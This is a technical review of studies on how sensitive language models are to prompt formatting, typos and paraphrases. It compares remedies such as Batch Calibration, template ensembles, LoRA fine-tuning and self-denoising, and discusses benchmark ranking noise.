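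Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, made a bigger change to the prompt. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each type. A model solves a question in one type if it gets at least two of the three wordings right. They then fine-tuned all the weights of GLM4-9B:

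| Training | Solved in at least one type (%) | Solved in all four (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 12.1 |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6 | 12.1 |
| 30% of questions in all four types, chosen at random | 90.4 | 17.0 |
| All questions in all four types | 92.2 | 19.6 |

The second and third rows use the same number of training prompts, so comparing them shows what variety adds. Mixing the four question types helped the model solve questions in all of them, but more multiple-choice practice did not.

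Liu and colleagues define robustness as the last column divided by the one before it. Training raises this ratio from 0.16 to 0.21, but the ratio is hard to interpret. Random guessing solves half of the true-or-false versions, which inflates the next-to-last column. The last column can't exceed the share solved in the hardest question type, and the untrained model solved only 25% of the fill-in-the-blank versions. Training raised that share to 33%, so part of the gain in robustness is better accuracy on an unfamiliar type of question. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, full training raised accuracy on open questions by only 1.2 points.

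Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), who include some of the researchers behind the 2025 comparison, describe an approach that may take less compute. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, they find that changing the prompt systematically shifts the outputs of the network's modules, and that this shift is one important cause of sensitivity. They fine-tune the model to remove the average shift and specify when doing so helps and when it doesn't. The method resembles Batch Calibration, which subtracts a constant bias from the final scores, but it makes the correction inside the network, as part of the weights.

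### Why did varied formats do so little in the 2025 comparison?

Seleznyov and colleagues used LoRA to train eight models on many formats, but only one had a lower spread across formats than with few-shot prompting. Training and test prompts came from the same tasks and the same pool of formats, so unfamiliar data can't explain this result. PAFT also used LoRA and greatly reduced the variation under similar conditions.

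Much of the contradiction may come from the baseline. Seleznyov and colleagues compared training with few-shot prompting, while the later studies compared it mainly with fine-tuning on a single template. Sadrieh and Štefánik also published few-shot results, so it is possible to apply the 2025 yardstick to their models. The table gives the spread in Rouge-L:

| Model | Few-shot prompting | Single template | One template per batch |
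|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.283 | 0.310 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.235 | 0.419 | 0.271 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.300 | 0.337 | 0.298 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.272 | 0.211 | 0.230 |
| Average | 0.273 | 0.319 | 0.250 |

Using one template per batch cuts the average spread by 22% compared with a single template, but by only 8% compared with few-shot prompting. In the few-shot comparison, spread barely changes on Qwen3-8B and increases on Llama 3.2 1B. This looks similar to the 2025 result. Spread is also a misleading measure here. Few-shot prompting has a small spread on Llama 3.2 1B only because the model does badly under every template, with a best score of 0.291.

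The scoring rule may account for more of it. Three of the methods in the 2025 comparison need the probabilities of the answer options, so Seleznyov and colleagues probably used probability ranking throughout. Sadrieh and Štefánik also report this measure. When they used probability ranking, switching from a single template to one template per batch raised the spread by 1.3 points on both Llama models and lowered it by 1.1 and 0.5 points on the Qwen models. The large gains on the small models appear only when the models write their answers.

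The kind of change in the prompt may also explain the difference. Seleznyov and colleagues varied only the layout, which the solved examples in a few-shot prompt already show the model. The later studies varied the wording, so the model had to work out what each new instruction meant, and training may help more with that. No study has trained the same model on both kinds of change and compared the gains.

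The model's state before training could matter too. Before training, the Llama models in the 2026 study mostly failed to answer in the required form, so training could teach them basic skills that an instruction-tuned model would already have. Qwen3-8B partly tests whether this matters, because it already followed the chat format as a base model. Training with shuffled templates still raised its worst score from 0.416 to 0.485, but Sadrieh advises caution with this model because its output layer was not trained.

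The remaining possible explanation is LoRA itself, though it is unlikely to be the only one, because PAFT used LoRA and still made an 8B model less sensitive to wording. In the 2026 study, using one template per batch raised the worst score by 0.14 and 0.15 on the two fully fine-tuned models, and changed it by +0.05 and −0.03 on the LoRA models. The LoRA models were also at least eight times as large, so these results don't show how much of the difference is due to LoRA. Training the two small models with LoRA as well would separate the effect of size from that of the training method, and each run would need only one GPU.

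## Which method did best in the unified comparison, and when did it fail?

LoRA with varied formats had the highest accuracy in the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues, but it hardly changed the spread across prompt formats. Batch Calibration reduced the spread on the most models and also raised accuracy, without labels or training. Its advantage over few-shot prompting disappeared when one class made up 90% of the questions.

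### Results with familiar data

The table reports accuracy and spread separately. Seleznyov and colleagues ranked five approaches on each task by Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), then averaged the ranks over tasks and models. The best possible rank is 1. MCC is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for a model that guesses or always chooses the same class.

| Method | Accuracy | Spread | Average rank | Runs per question | Extra labelled examples |
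|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | baseline | baseline | 2.9 | 1 | none |
| Batch Calibration | higher on all 8 models | significantly lower on 6 | 2.6 | 1, with a batch of questions | none |
| Template Ensembles | lower | significantly lower on 4 | 3.5 | 5 | none |
| Sensitivity-Aware Decoding | no figure in the text | shown only in a chart | 4.3 | at least 5 | none |
| LoRA with varied formats | much higher | lower on 1, tied on 6, higher on 1 | 1.7 | 1, after training | up to 1,000 per task |
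| LoRA with a consistency loss | below LoRA with varied formats | above LoRA with varied formats | not ranked | 1, after training | up to 1,000 per task |

#### Batch Calibration

Six significant reductions in eight tests are far more than chance would produce. Since Batch Calibration reduced the spread and can only remove a bias towards one option that is the same for every question, such biases must account for a noticeable part of the spread in these models.

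This result is better than the 2023 paper suggested, since calibration hardly reduced the variation between ten templates there. This may be because some of the 2025 formats also change how the options are numbered, and therefore which symbols the model chooses between. Zhou and colleagues had found large gains when they changed the words that stand for the answers. But only 19 of the 52 tasks are multiple-choice, and Seleznyov and colleagues don't report them separately, so this is a guess.

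The average ranks make the gain in accuracy look less uniform. Batch Calibration is only 0.3 places ahead of few-shot prompting, although its average accuracy is higher on every model. Large gains on a few tasks could produce this pattern. For example, a method that gained 20 points on 10 tasks and lost 1 point on the other 42 would raise average accuracy by 3 points while doing worse on most tasks. (The numbers in this example and in the other worked examples below are invented.)

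#### Template Ensembles

Four significant reductions are also too many to attribute to chance. Seleznyov and colleagues did not test ensembles against Batch Calibration, so these reductions don't show that ensembles reduce the spread less than Batch Calibration does.

The loss of accuracy may partly come from how accuracy was summarised. The comparison used the median accuracy over ten formats for each task. A median ignores a few bad formats, so they don't lower the score for few-shot prompting, but they can still lower the score for ensembles. If two of the ten formats are bad, 78% of the possible five-format ensembles contain at least one of them, and a single bad format can distort the ensemble's average.

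The median is a poor summary for a method meant to protect users from bad formats. Suppose eight formats score 70% and two score 40%, and an ensemble scores 71% if it includes no bad format and 66% if it includes one. The median is then 70% for few-shot prompting and about 66% for ensembles, so ensembles look 4 points worse. But the mean is 64% for few-shot prompting and 67% for ensembles, so a user who can't tell good formats from bad ones would gain 3 points on average by using an ensemble. The published figures don't show whether using the mean would change the real results in this way.

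#### Sensitivity-Aware Decoding

Seleznyov and colleagues leave this method out of their discussion of spread. Its average rank of 4.3 was the worst of the five, so even if it made some models steadier, it took at least five times the computation and gave worse answers than few-shot prompting. Because this was the simplified version, the result is weak evidence about the original method.

#### The two versions of LoRA

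The accuracy of LoRA with varied formats is unsurprising because it was trained on labelled examples of the same tasks. Spread fell significantly in one case and rose significantly in another, so the results show no consistent effect.

A user might still prefer it to Batch Calibration. If a model's typical accuracy rises by ten points and the spread across formats stays the same, its accuracy under the worst format usually rises by about ten points too.

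Adding the consistency loss to varied formats worsened both accuracy and spread on every model for which Seleznyov and colleagues show results. Their published settings don't include the weight on this loss, and a badly chosen weight can ruin the method, so the result would be weak evidence by itself. However, it agrees with a later result from Sadrieh and Štefánik.

### When one class dominates

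In many real tasks, the classes are very unequal in size. For example, most messages that a moderation system checks are harmless. To imitate this imbalance, Seleznyov and colleagues removed questions from each task until the most frequent class made up 90% and the others were equally represented in the remaining 10%.

This makes the test smaller as well as less balanced. If 1,000 questions were split evenly between two classes, 500 of one class and 56 of the other would remain. If they were split evenly among four, 250 of one class and about nine of each of the others would remain. Results for single tasks are therefore much noisier than in the main test.

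Accuracy is misleading in this setting, because a model that always chose the common class would be right 90% of the time. That is why the comparison uses MCC. For two classes, A and B, the formula is:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For class-A questions, TP is the number that the model answers with A, and FN is the number it answers with B. For class-B questions, TN is the number it answers with B, and FP is the number it answers with A.

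| Average rank | Default classes | One class at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA with varied formats | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Few-shot prompting | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Batch Calibration | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Template Ensembles | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity-Aware Decoding | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Batch Calibration fell behind few-shot prompting and almost to the level of Template Ensembles. The five ranks always add up to 15, so when one method drops, others must rise. The other methods' small improvements in rank are therefore not evidence that they cope well with unequal classes. Every method's MCC fell on the largest model of each family, and Batch Calibration's fell the most.

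#### Why the subtraction goes wrong

As before, let the margin be the log-probability of A minus that of B. Suppose the margin averages +1 on questions where A is correct and −1 where B is correct, and the format adds a push b to every question. If a share s of the batch belongs to class A, the average margin is:

b + s · 1 + (1 − s) · (−1) = b + (2s − 1)

With equal classes, s is 0.5 and the average is b, so subtracting it removes only the format's bias. With 90% of the questions in class A, the average is b + 0.8. The extra 0.8 arises because the model correctly predicts A for most questions, but Batch Calibration subtracts it as if it were bias.

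To see the effect on the answers, let the margins within each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and take a format with no push at all:

| Situation | Class A correct | Class B correct | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes, with or without calibration | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.68 |
| 90% class A, uncalibrated | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.49 |
| 90% class A, calibrated | 58% | 96% | 62% | 0.33 |

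After calibration, the model answers A on only about half of the questions, although A is correct on 90% of them. Seleznyov and colleagues call this an implicit bias towards uniform prediction on their poster.

In the first two rows, the uncalibrated model is equally good at recognising both classes in both tests, yet its MCC falls from 0.68 to 0.49 because one class has become rare. Some of the drop in MCC for all methods therefore comes from the measure itself. Seleznyov and colleagues attribute LoRA's drop to its training on evenly distributed classes. That may be right, but LoRA's MCC would probably have fallen somewhat even without such training.

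Calibration can fail in this way and still make the answers stable across formats. For example, three formats might shift the margin by −0.8, 0 and +0.8. With 90% of the questions in class A, the uncalibrated accuracies are 62%, 84% and 93%, a spread of 31 points. Batch Calibration removes these shifts completely, so the spread falls to zero, but accuracy under every format is then 62%, the same as the worst format without calibration. Seleznyov and colleagues report only MCC for the unbalanced test, so their results don't show whether Batch Calibration still reduced the spread there.

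The amount wrongly subtracted grows steadily with the imbalance. In the example, it is 0.2 when 60% of the questions belong to class A, 0.4 at 70% and 0.6 at 80%. Calibration can still be worthwhile if the format itself biases the scores by more than that. Seleznyov and colleagues tested only the 90% case, so we can't tell from their results how unequal the classes must be before few-shot prompting works better.

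#### Can better class frequencies repair it?

On their poster, Seleznyov and colleagues recommend a "data-aware prior", which means giving the calibration an estimate of how common each class really is. They do not report testing this fix.

A simple version would sort the questions by margin and answer A on the top 90%. In the example, this gets 96% of class A and 61% of class B right, for an accuracy of 92% and an MCC of 0.57, which is better than the uncalibrated model. It also keeps the main advantage of Batch Calibration. If a format shifts every margin by the same amount, the order of the questions stays the same, and so do the answers.

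It is hard to find out that the share is 90%. The batch average isn't enough, since an average margin of 0.8 could come from a format that pushes towards A when the classes are equal, or from a batch of mostly A when the format has no effect. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023), which proposes a related correction, also assumes equal class frequencies. It acknowledges that this is untrue in realistic cases and that the frequencies are hard to estimate from a few labelled examples and an unlabelled test set.

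It mentions experiments with two standard estimators. One of them, BBSE (black box shift estimation), works backwards from the share of questions on which the model chooses A. In the example, the model chooses A on 84.1% of class-A questions and 15.9% of class-B questions when the format has no push. If it chooses A on 77.3% of a new batch, the share s of class A must satisfy:

0.841 s + 0.159 (1 − s) = 0.773

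The solution is 0.90, which is correct. But a format with a push of 0.8 would raise the share of A answers to 91%, and the same equation would give an impossible 110%, because it treats the format's push as a difference in class frequencies. To avoid this, the user would have to measure the model's error rates separately for each format, which requires labelled examples.

Estimating a class's frequency takes few labels. A random sample of 100 labelled questions would estimate a share of 90% with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The user could instead calculate the batch average from a small labelled set with equal numbers of each class. That average would contain only the format's bias, so subtracting it would be safe for any mixture of classes. Either approach needs far fewer labels than the 1,000 per task that LoRA had.

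Some indirect evidence suggests that labels help where the classes are unequal. Zhou and colleagues used labels to choose how strongly to apply the correction. Accuracy rose most on CB, where one of three classes is rare (from 75.0% to 83.9%), and on MRPC, where about two thirds of the sentence pairs are paraphrases (from 68.6% to 74.3%). On the three rounds of ANLI, whose classes are about equal, accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points. CB has only 56 test questions, so its gain amounts to five more correct answers, but the overall pattern matches what the arithmetic predicts.

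#### Equal classes are not always enough

Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, applied Batch Calibration to a task with classes of exactly equal size. Two open models, with 14 and 22 billion parameters, classified whether five lines from a computer system's log showed a fault. Models often answer "fault" far too many times on such tasks. Neither Batch Calibration nor contextual calibration consistently corrected the balance of answers across the prompting strategies.

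One possible reason is that subtracting the average makes the margins average zero but doesn't make half of them positive. If eight margins are 0.5 and two are 6, the model chooses A on all ten questions. After subtracting the average of 1.6, it chooses A on only two, so a strong preference for A has become a strong preference for B. Patel and colleagues measured the balance of the answers under different amounts of context, not the spread across formats, so their result doesn't contradict the six reductions of 2025. But it suggests that users should check the share of each answer before and after calibration.

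### New combinations of familiar parts

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested LoRA on data unlike its training data. They built test formats from parts that had all occurred in training, but never in that combination. For example, the model might have been trained on capitalised field names with colons and lower-case field names with hyphens, then tested on capitalised field names with hyphens. A model that has learned to ignore each part separately should handle the new combination, but one that has only become used to certain whole formats might not.

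Neither accuracy nor robustness changed much. For robustness, this says very little, as Seleznyov and colleagues themselves suggest. Compare two methods on a model whose spread is 16 points under few-shot prompting:

| Spread in points (invented) | Familiar combinations | New combinations | Gain on familiar | Gain on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 8 | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Method Y | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

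Method X fails the test because it loses almost all of its benefit on new combinations. Method Y had no benefit to lose, which is the only reason it seems to pass. LoRA is similar to method Y, since it didn't consistently reduce the spread even on familiar combinations. LoRA's result therefore can't show that a model trained to ignore format would keep ignoring it in new combinations. Testing this requires a method that works in the default test.

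The accuracy result is more informative because LoRA had a large gain to lose. It kept most of that gain, so what it had learned about the tasks didn't depend on the combinations of capitals, separators and spacing in its training prompts.

### Training data from another source

Seleznyov and colleagues then kept the varied formats but replaced the training questions with ones from OpenHermes 2.5, a large collection of synthetic tasks and answers for training language models. To find tasks with clear labels, they selected the roughly 50,000 examples with answers of at most 20 characters.

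When LoRA was trained on varied formats but not on the test tasks, its accuracy fell below that of few-shot prompting. The amount of data can't be the reason, because the original training set was about the same size, with at most 1,000 examples from each of 52 tasks. The difference must come from the content of the examples, so most of LoRA's lead in the main comparison was probably due to practice on the test tasks. This result partly makes up for the missing control described earlier, a LoRA model trained on the same tasks in a single format.

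The drop below few-shot prompting needs a further explanation, since useless training would have left the models unchanged. The eight models had already been instruction-tuned, and more training on narrower data can damage existing abilities. The selection rule may also have let through many short answers, such as names and numbers, that don't involve choosing from a list. Seleznyov and colleagues note that other data or settings might work better.

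Sadrieh and Štefánik's results support that caution, since their best multi-template method beat few-shot prompting on unfamiliar tasks. But their models had not been instruction-tuned, so they had more to learn. Training on other tasks can therefore help, but the 2025 result shows that a company can't expect an improvement from training on a general collection of examples in varied formats.

### How far the ranking carries over

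All eight models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and the number of models on which a method succeeds depends on how sensitive those models already are. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured the spread of four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on seven question-answering tasks and found that the average spread differed by a factor of more than 30 between models. A method that halves the spread would remove ten points from a model with a spread of 20 but only a third of a point from a model with a thirtieth of that spread, and a test on 52 tasks would probably count the smaller improvement as a tie. Batch Calibration, which succeeded on six models, and Template Ensembles, which succeeded on four, could therefore succeed on fewer steadier models, even if each method still reduced the spread by the same proportion.

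The fixed answer lists matter most for Batch Calibration, which is undefined without them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that one could calibrate only the first token of a short written answer, since the rest mostly follows from it. That is plausible for an answer like "Venus" but not for a page of reasoning, which may begin with "Let" whatever the answer is. LoRA can be trained on answers of any length, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would make longer answers steadier.

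The failure with unequal classes comes from the subtraction itself, so it can happen with large models as well as small ones, and a better model may lose more accuracy. If the margins in the earlier example averaged +3 and −3 instead of +1 and −1, the uncalibrated model would be right on 99.9% of the questions. With 90% of the questions in class A, Batch Calibration would subtract 2.4 from every margin, and accuracy would fall to 75%.

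## Does the ranking of methods depend on the kind of perturbation?

Seleznyov and colleagues changed only the layout of their prompts. People also make typos, choose different words and add remarks, and a method that works for changes in separators may not help with typos. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on typos and replaced words. The best method for typos ranked third for replaced words.

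### Kinds of perturbation

The examples below use the invented planet question from earlier.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Layout | "QUESTION-" instead of "Question:" |
| Padding | five quotation marks before and after the prompt |
| Typos | "Which plamet is closer to teh Sun?" |
| Word substitution | "Which planet is nearer to the Sun?" |
| Sentence structure | "The planet closer to the Sun is which?" |
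| Paraphrase | "Which of these planets has the smaller orbit?" |
| Added context | "You are an astronomy teacher." before the question |
| Separator | "#" instead of a new line between solved examples |

Where the change occurs also matters. Many prompts combine a shared instruction with a single question. A typo in the instruction can affect every answer, while a typo in a question affects only the answer to that question. Batch Calibration should handle typos in the instruction better, since it removes only bias that all questions share. Seleznyov and colleagues didn't test the method on typos, so this is only a prediction from its formula.

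#### Random changes and searched changes

A researcher can draw perturbations at random or search for the ones that do the most harm. The results differ greatly. If random rewordings cost 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the worst of 100 will cost about 9.5. (These numbers are invented.)

*PromptRobust* used searches of this kind, and its results suggest that much of the harm is specific to the model used in the search. Changes found by searching on ChatGPT itself lowered its scores by 18% on average, while changes found by searching on two other models, Flan-T5-large and UL2, lowered them by only about 5% or 6%. Random changes give a better estimate of what an ordinary user will experience, because that user doesn't try a hundred versions of a prompt and keep the worst.

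### Repairing the instruction first

Agrawal and colleagues searched for changes that lower accuracy. They started with six instructions for each of three tasks: judging grammar (CoLA), deciding whether a text answers a question (QNLI) and classifying film reviews (SST-2). They altered each instruction with two existing tools. DeepWordBug makes typos, such as "Evaluane the sentiment" for "Evaluate the sentiment", and TextFooler replaces words, as in "Estimating the emotion". At each step, they tried many edits and kept the one that lowered accuracy most. They did not change class names or common words such as "the".

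The models were Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large. Agrawal and colleagues tested these remedies:

- **Self-denoising** asks the model to repair the instruction before using it. The request includes three examples of damaged instructions with their originals.
- **Iterative self-denoising** repeats the repair until the text stops changing, up to five times.
- **Fine-tuned iterative self-denoising** first trains the model, using LoRA, on 2,882 pairs of damaged and original texts.
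- **Instruction ensembling** has the model write five repaired versions, answers each question with all five and takes a majority vote.
- **Representation alignment** trains the model, on the same pairs, to give a damaged instruction a similar internal vector to the original.
- **Perplexity smoothing** replaces important words with alternatives that a small language model finds less surprising.

The table gives the performance drop rate, which is the share of clean accuracy that the model loses. The last column gives the reduction in the average drop.

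| Remedy | Drop with typos (%) | Drop with replaced words (%) | Average reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 17.4 | |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0 | 18.2 | −16 |
| Instruction ensembling | 3.7 | 13.0 | 33 |
| Representation alignment | 5.3 | 11.3 | 34 |
| Self-denoising | 1.6 | 13.0 | 42 |
| Iterative self-denoising | 1.5 | 12.5 | 44 |
| Fine-tuned iterative self-denoising | 3.0 | 7.2 | 59 |

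The untrained iterative repair removed 81% of the drop on typos but only 28% on replaced words, while the fine-tuned one removed 61% and 59%. Ensembling and representation alignment have almost equal averages, but ensembling did better on typos and alignment did better on replaced words. Perplexity smoothing came last on both.

The average column favours methods that work on replaced words, because replaced words caused the larger initial drop. If both kinds counted equally, the fine-tuned repair would lead the untrained one by 60% to 54% instead of 59% to 44%. By the table's figures, the untrained version has the smaller average drop once typos make up more than about 78% of the damaged instructions, so it is the better choice for someone who expects mostly typos.

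Typos are probably easier to repair than replaced words because a misspelt word usually has one obvious correction, while replacing a word may lose the original meaning. In one of the three examples that Agrawal and colleagues show the model, "sentences" has become "condemns", and the original can't be recovered from that word alone. The untrained repair worked far better on typos even though all three examples contain replaced words and none contains a typo.

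#### Did the training data include the test perturbations?

Agrawal and colleagues took the fine-tuning pairs from four datasets that they did not use for testing, but the pairs included texts damaged by DeepWordBug and TextFooler, the same two tools that damaged the test instructions. So the 59% measures how well the trained model repairs familiar kinds of damage in new texts. Testing it on an unfamiliar kind would require leaving one tool out of the training data. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) has a similar limitation because it matches the test perturbations to those used in fine-tuning.

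The overlap may explain part of the lead over the untrained remedies, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuned repair beat representation alignment, because both methods used the same pairs.

#### Cost and scope

Repairing a shared instruction takes little compute. For all of QNLI's roughly 5,500 test questions, the iterative method needs at most five extra runs in total, while an ensemble of five needs about 22,000. The repair also reduced accuracy on clean instructions only slightly, from an average of 80.1% without a remedy to between 79.1% and 80.0% with the three forms of self-denoising.

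These results can't be compared directly with the 2025 ranking, because the ensemble here votes over repaired instructions, whereas a Template Ensemble averages probabilities over layouts. Self-denoising may also do little against layout changes, since "QUESTION-" is not a mistake and there is no original to restore.

### Random changes across eight models

Romanou and colleagues, whose *Brittlebench* comes from Meta, tested a much wider range of perturbations in the version of October 2026. They applied 15 random changes in four categories:

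- **Word-level changes:** typos, missing common words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation and random runs of spaces.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end of the prompt.
- **Added context:** a persona, an emotional remark or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases:** new vocabulary, new sentence structure or free rewriting, all written by GPT-4o.

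The main test used six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. For each category, the table gives the accuracy points lost under the most harmful change when the prompt had no solved examples.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
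| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

No model is the most robust in every column. GPT-5 lost the least from padding and the most from paraphrases, while Llama 3.1 8B did the reverse. Losses in the word-level column look slightly larger by comparison because its figures are the worst of six changes, while those in the other columns are the worst of three.

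Even within a single category, such as "padding", perturbations can differ widely in their effect. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points, new lines lowered it by 1.6, and spaces had no effect. A researcher who tested a remedy for padding on this model with spaces alone would therefore have no drop to reduce.

The amount of damage matters too. The default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, which produces far more typos than most people make. Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 points and the open models' scores by 7 to 9. *perturber* (2026), a tool for generating perturbations, reports an average loss of only 2.3 points for realistic typos on 1,172 questions, although differences between models may also contribute to the gap.

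#### Did the questions keep their meaning?

Romanou and colleagues count a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to find it. They had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest kinds of word-level change, and it found five that failed this test. In some of these, splitting "greater than" or dropping "of" had changed a relation between quantities.

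Three experts also labelled a smaller sample, and their labels suggest a higher failure rate. They agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of the labels, so if GPT-5 accepted nearly every question there too, the experts must have rejected about 6%. If a model scores 80% on four-option questions, having to guess on 6% of them would lower its score by about 3 points. Damaged questions could therefore explain much of the word-level losses.

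Romanou and colleagues also tested HumanEval, where the model writes short programs. Word-level changes lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1%, mainly because the model copied the broken words into its code. For example, it named a variable "numbe r", which made the program fail, whereas the same split word would hardly matter in a history question.

#### Solved examples, pairs of changes and reasoning

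Adding solved examples to the prompt may also reduce sensitivity, but its value depends on the perturbation. The examples reduced the loss from typos on four of the six open models but increased the loss from quotation marks on four of the six. On Qwen3 8B, the loss from quotation marks was 16.5 points without examples and 27.3 with them. *PromptRobust* had found a more uniform benefit, with drops averaging 21% when the prompt included solved examples and about 33% when it did not.

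Real messages often contain several imperfections at once. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of perturbations to MMLU questions for Qwen3 8B, and some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than single changes did. The order of the two changes also affected the result. Such interactions are a problem for remedies tested on only one change at a time.

Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its reasoning helped only a little. Three word-level changes lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without reasoning, a loss of 2.8 points, and from 93.0% to 90.6% with reasoning, a loss of 2.4 points. The starting accuracies are higher than the model's 78.6% in the main test because these figures exclude answers that the scoring program could not read. The perturbations also slightly lowered the quality of the reasoning, as judged by GPT-5.

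### How many ranking changes are due to chance?

Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. They ran each prompt only once, so they could not measure how often the ranking would have changed without any perturbation.

By a rough calculation, two runs on the unchanged prompt would rank the six models differently about 26% of the time, usually because the fourth and fifth models swap places. The calculation assumes that the models' average scores on the clean questions (81.5%, 78.5%, 75.7%, 66.4%, 64.7% and 43.5%) are their true accuracies on a benchmark of 500 questions. It also assumes that 10% of each model's answers switch between right and wrong from one run to the next. The gap between two models then has a standard deviation of √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points.

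The result depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of answers switch. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual test of routing decisions, systems trained by the same recipe with different random seeds disagreed on 2.7% of the items. If 2.7% of answers switched instead, the rankings would differ 2% of the time, and with fully deterministic decoding they would never differ.

Drawing new questions adds more uncertainty. If any two models differ in correctness on 20% of the questions, two independent samples of 500 would rank the six models differently about half the time. This is not the right baseline for the 63%, since Romanou and colleagues kept the same questions, but it shows how little an exact ranking can mean. Other studies have found the same with real data:

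- *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resampled the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and could not separate the top 13 models. Under a different resampling scheme, which allowed for tasks from the same repository, the leading group shrank to four.
- *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that a full ranking of eight models did not survive resampling of the prompts. Another reasonable rule for handling repeated measurements was enough to move three models.

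Romanou and colleagues' results suggest that near-ties inflate the 63%. With solved examples in the prompt, even the mildest perturbations changed the ranking in about half of the tasks, although some of these perturbations barely affected accuracy.

But chance can't easily explain why new lines at both ends of the prompt disturbed the rankings so much more than spaces around punctuation did, because randomness between runs should affect both about equally. Large changes in rank are also more reliable than small ones. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found that moves of three or more places kept their direction in at least 97.7% of resamples, although neighbouring models often overlapped. The simplest check would be to run the clean prompt twice and count how often the ranking changes.

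### One character between examples

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between solved examples. They tried 30 separators, including a new line, "#" and "?". MMLU scores varied across separators by 16 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 18 for Llama 3.1 8B, 23 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B.

GPT-4o had a spread of 46 points, but two separators caused most of it. Accuracy was 33% with "?" and 49% with ":", while the other 28 separators ranged from 61% to 79%. The exclamation mark gave the highest MMLU score on three of the four open models and the third-lowest on GPT-4o, so a good separator for one model can be a poor one for another. Su and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o's probabilities, so they scored its written answers instead. This change in scoring may account for some of the difference between GPT-4o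 and the open models.

The spread depends as much on the benchmark as on the model. Across the same 30 separators, Qwen 2.5 7B's scores had a spread of 23 points on MMLU but only 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

Su and colleagues write that the choice of separator can put any model in the lead. Their MMLU tables support this only if the separator can be chosen separately for each model. When the three smaller models use the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 separators, Gemma with five and Llama 3.1 8B with none.

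They also tested two remedies, the first of which was fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B with randomly varied separators. This gave lower average MMLU accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning (55.3% versus 57.4%) and a wider spread (2.2 points versus 1.2). It was a poor test of the remedy, because ordinary fine-tuning alone left the model with almost no sensitivity to remove.

The second remedy is a line at the start of the prompt that names the separator. Su and colleagues tested it on three models and three benchmarks, and average accuracy rose in all nine combinations, by 1.5 to 28 points. The spread fell in only five of the nine and rose in the other four, according to their full tables, though they present the result as a gain in robustness. On CommonsenseQA, the average for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30% to 58%, while its spread grew from 29 points to 46. The line also tells the model that questions with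 answers will follow, which may have helped by itself. A control with the same line but no named separator would have settled this.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

In addition to the synonym test described earlier, Kostić and colleagues changed sentence structure while keeping the words. A program analysed each sentence's grammar and chose a suitable change, such as turning active into passive. Llama 3.3 70B then rewrote the sentence.

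| Average loss over 23 models | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, accuracy points | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD, points of word overlap (F1) | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| AMEGA, points out of 50 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on grammar. But the gap between the effects of changing words and changing grammar is large on MMLU and small on SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a passage. This may simply be because they replaced words in MMLU's answer options too, turning "Hierarchy of needs" into "Ladder of necessities", but kept the answer intact in SQuAD's passages.

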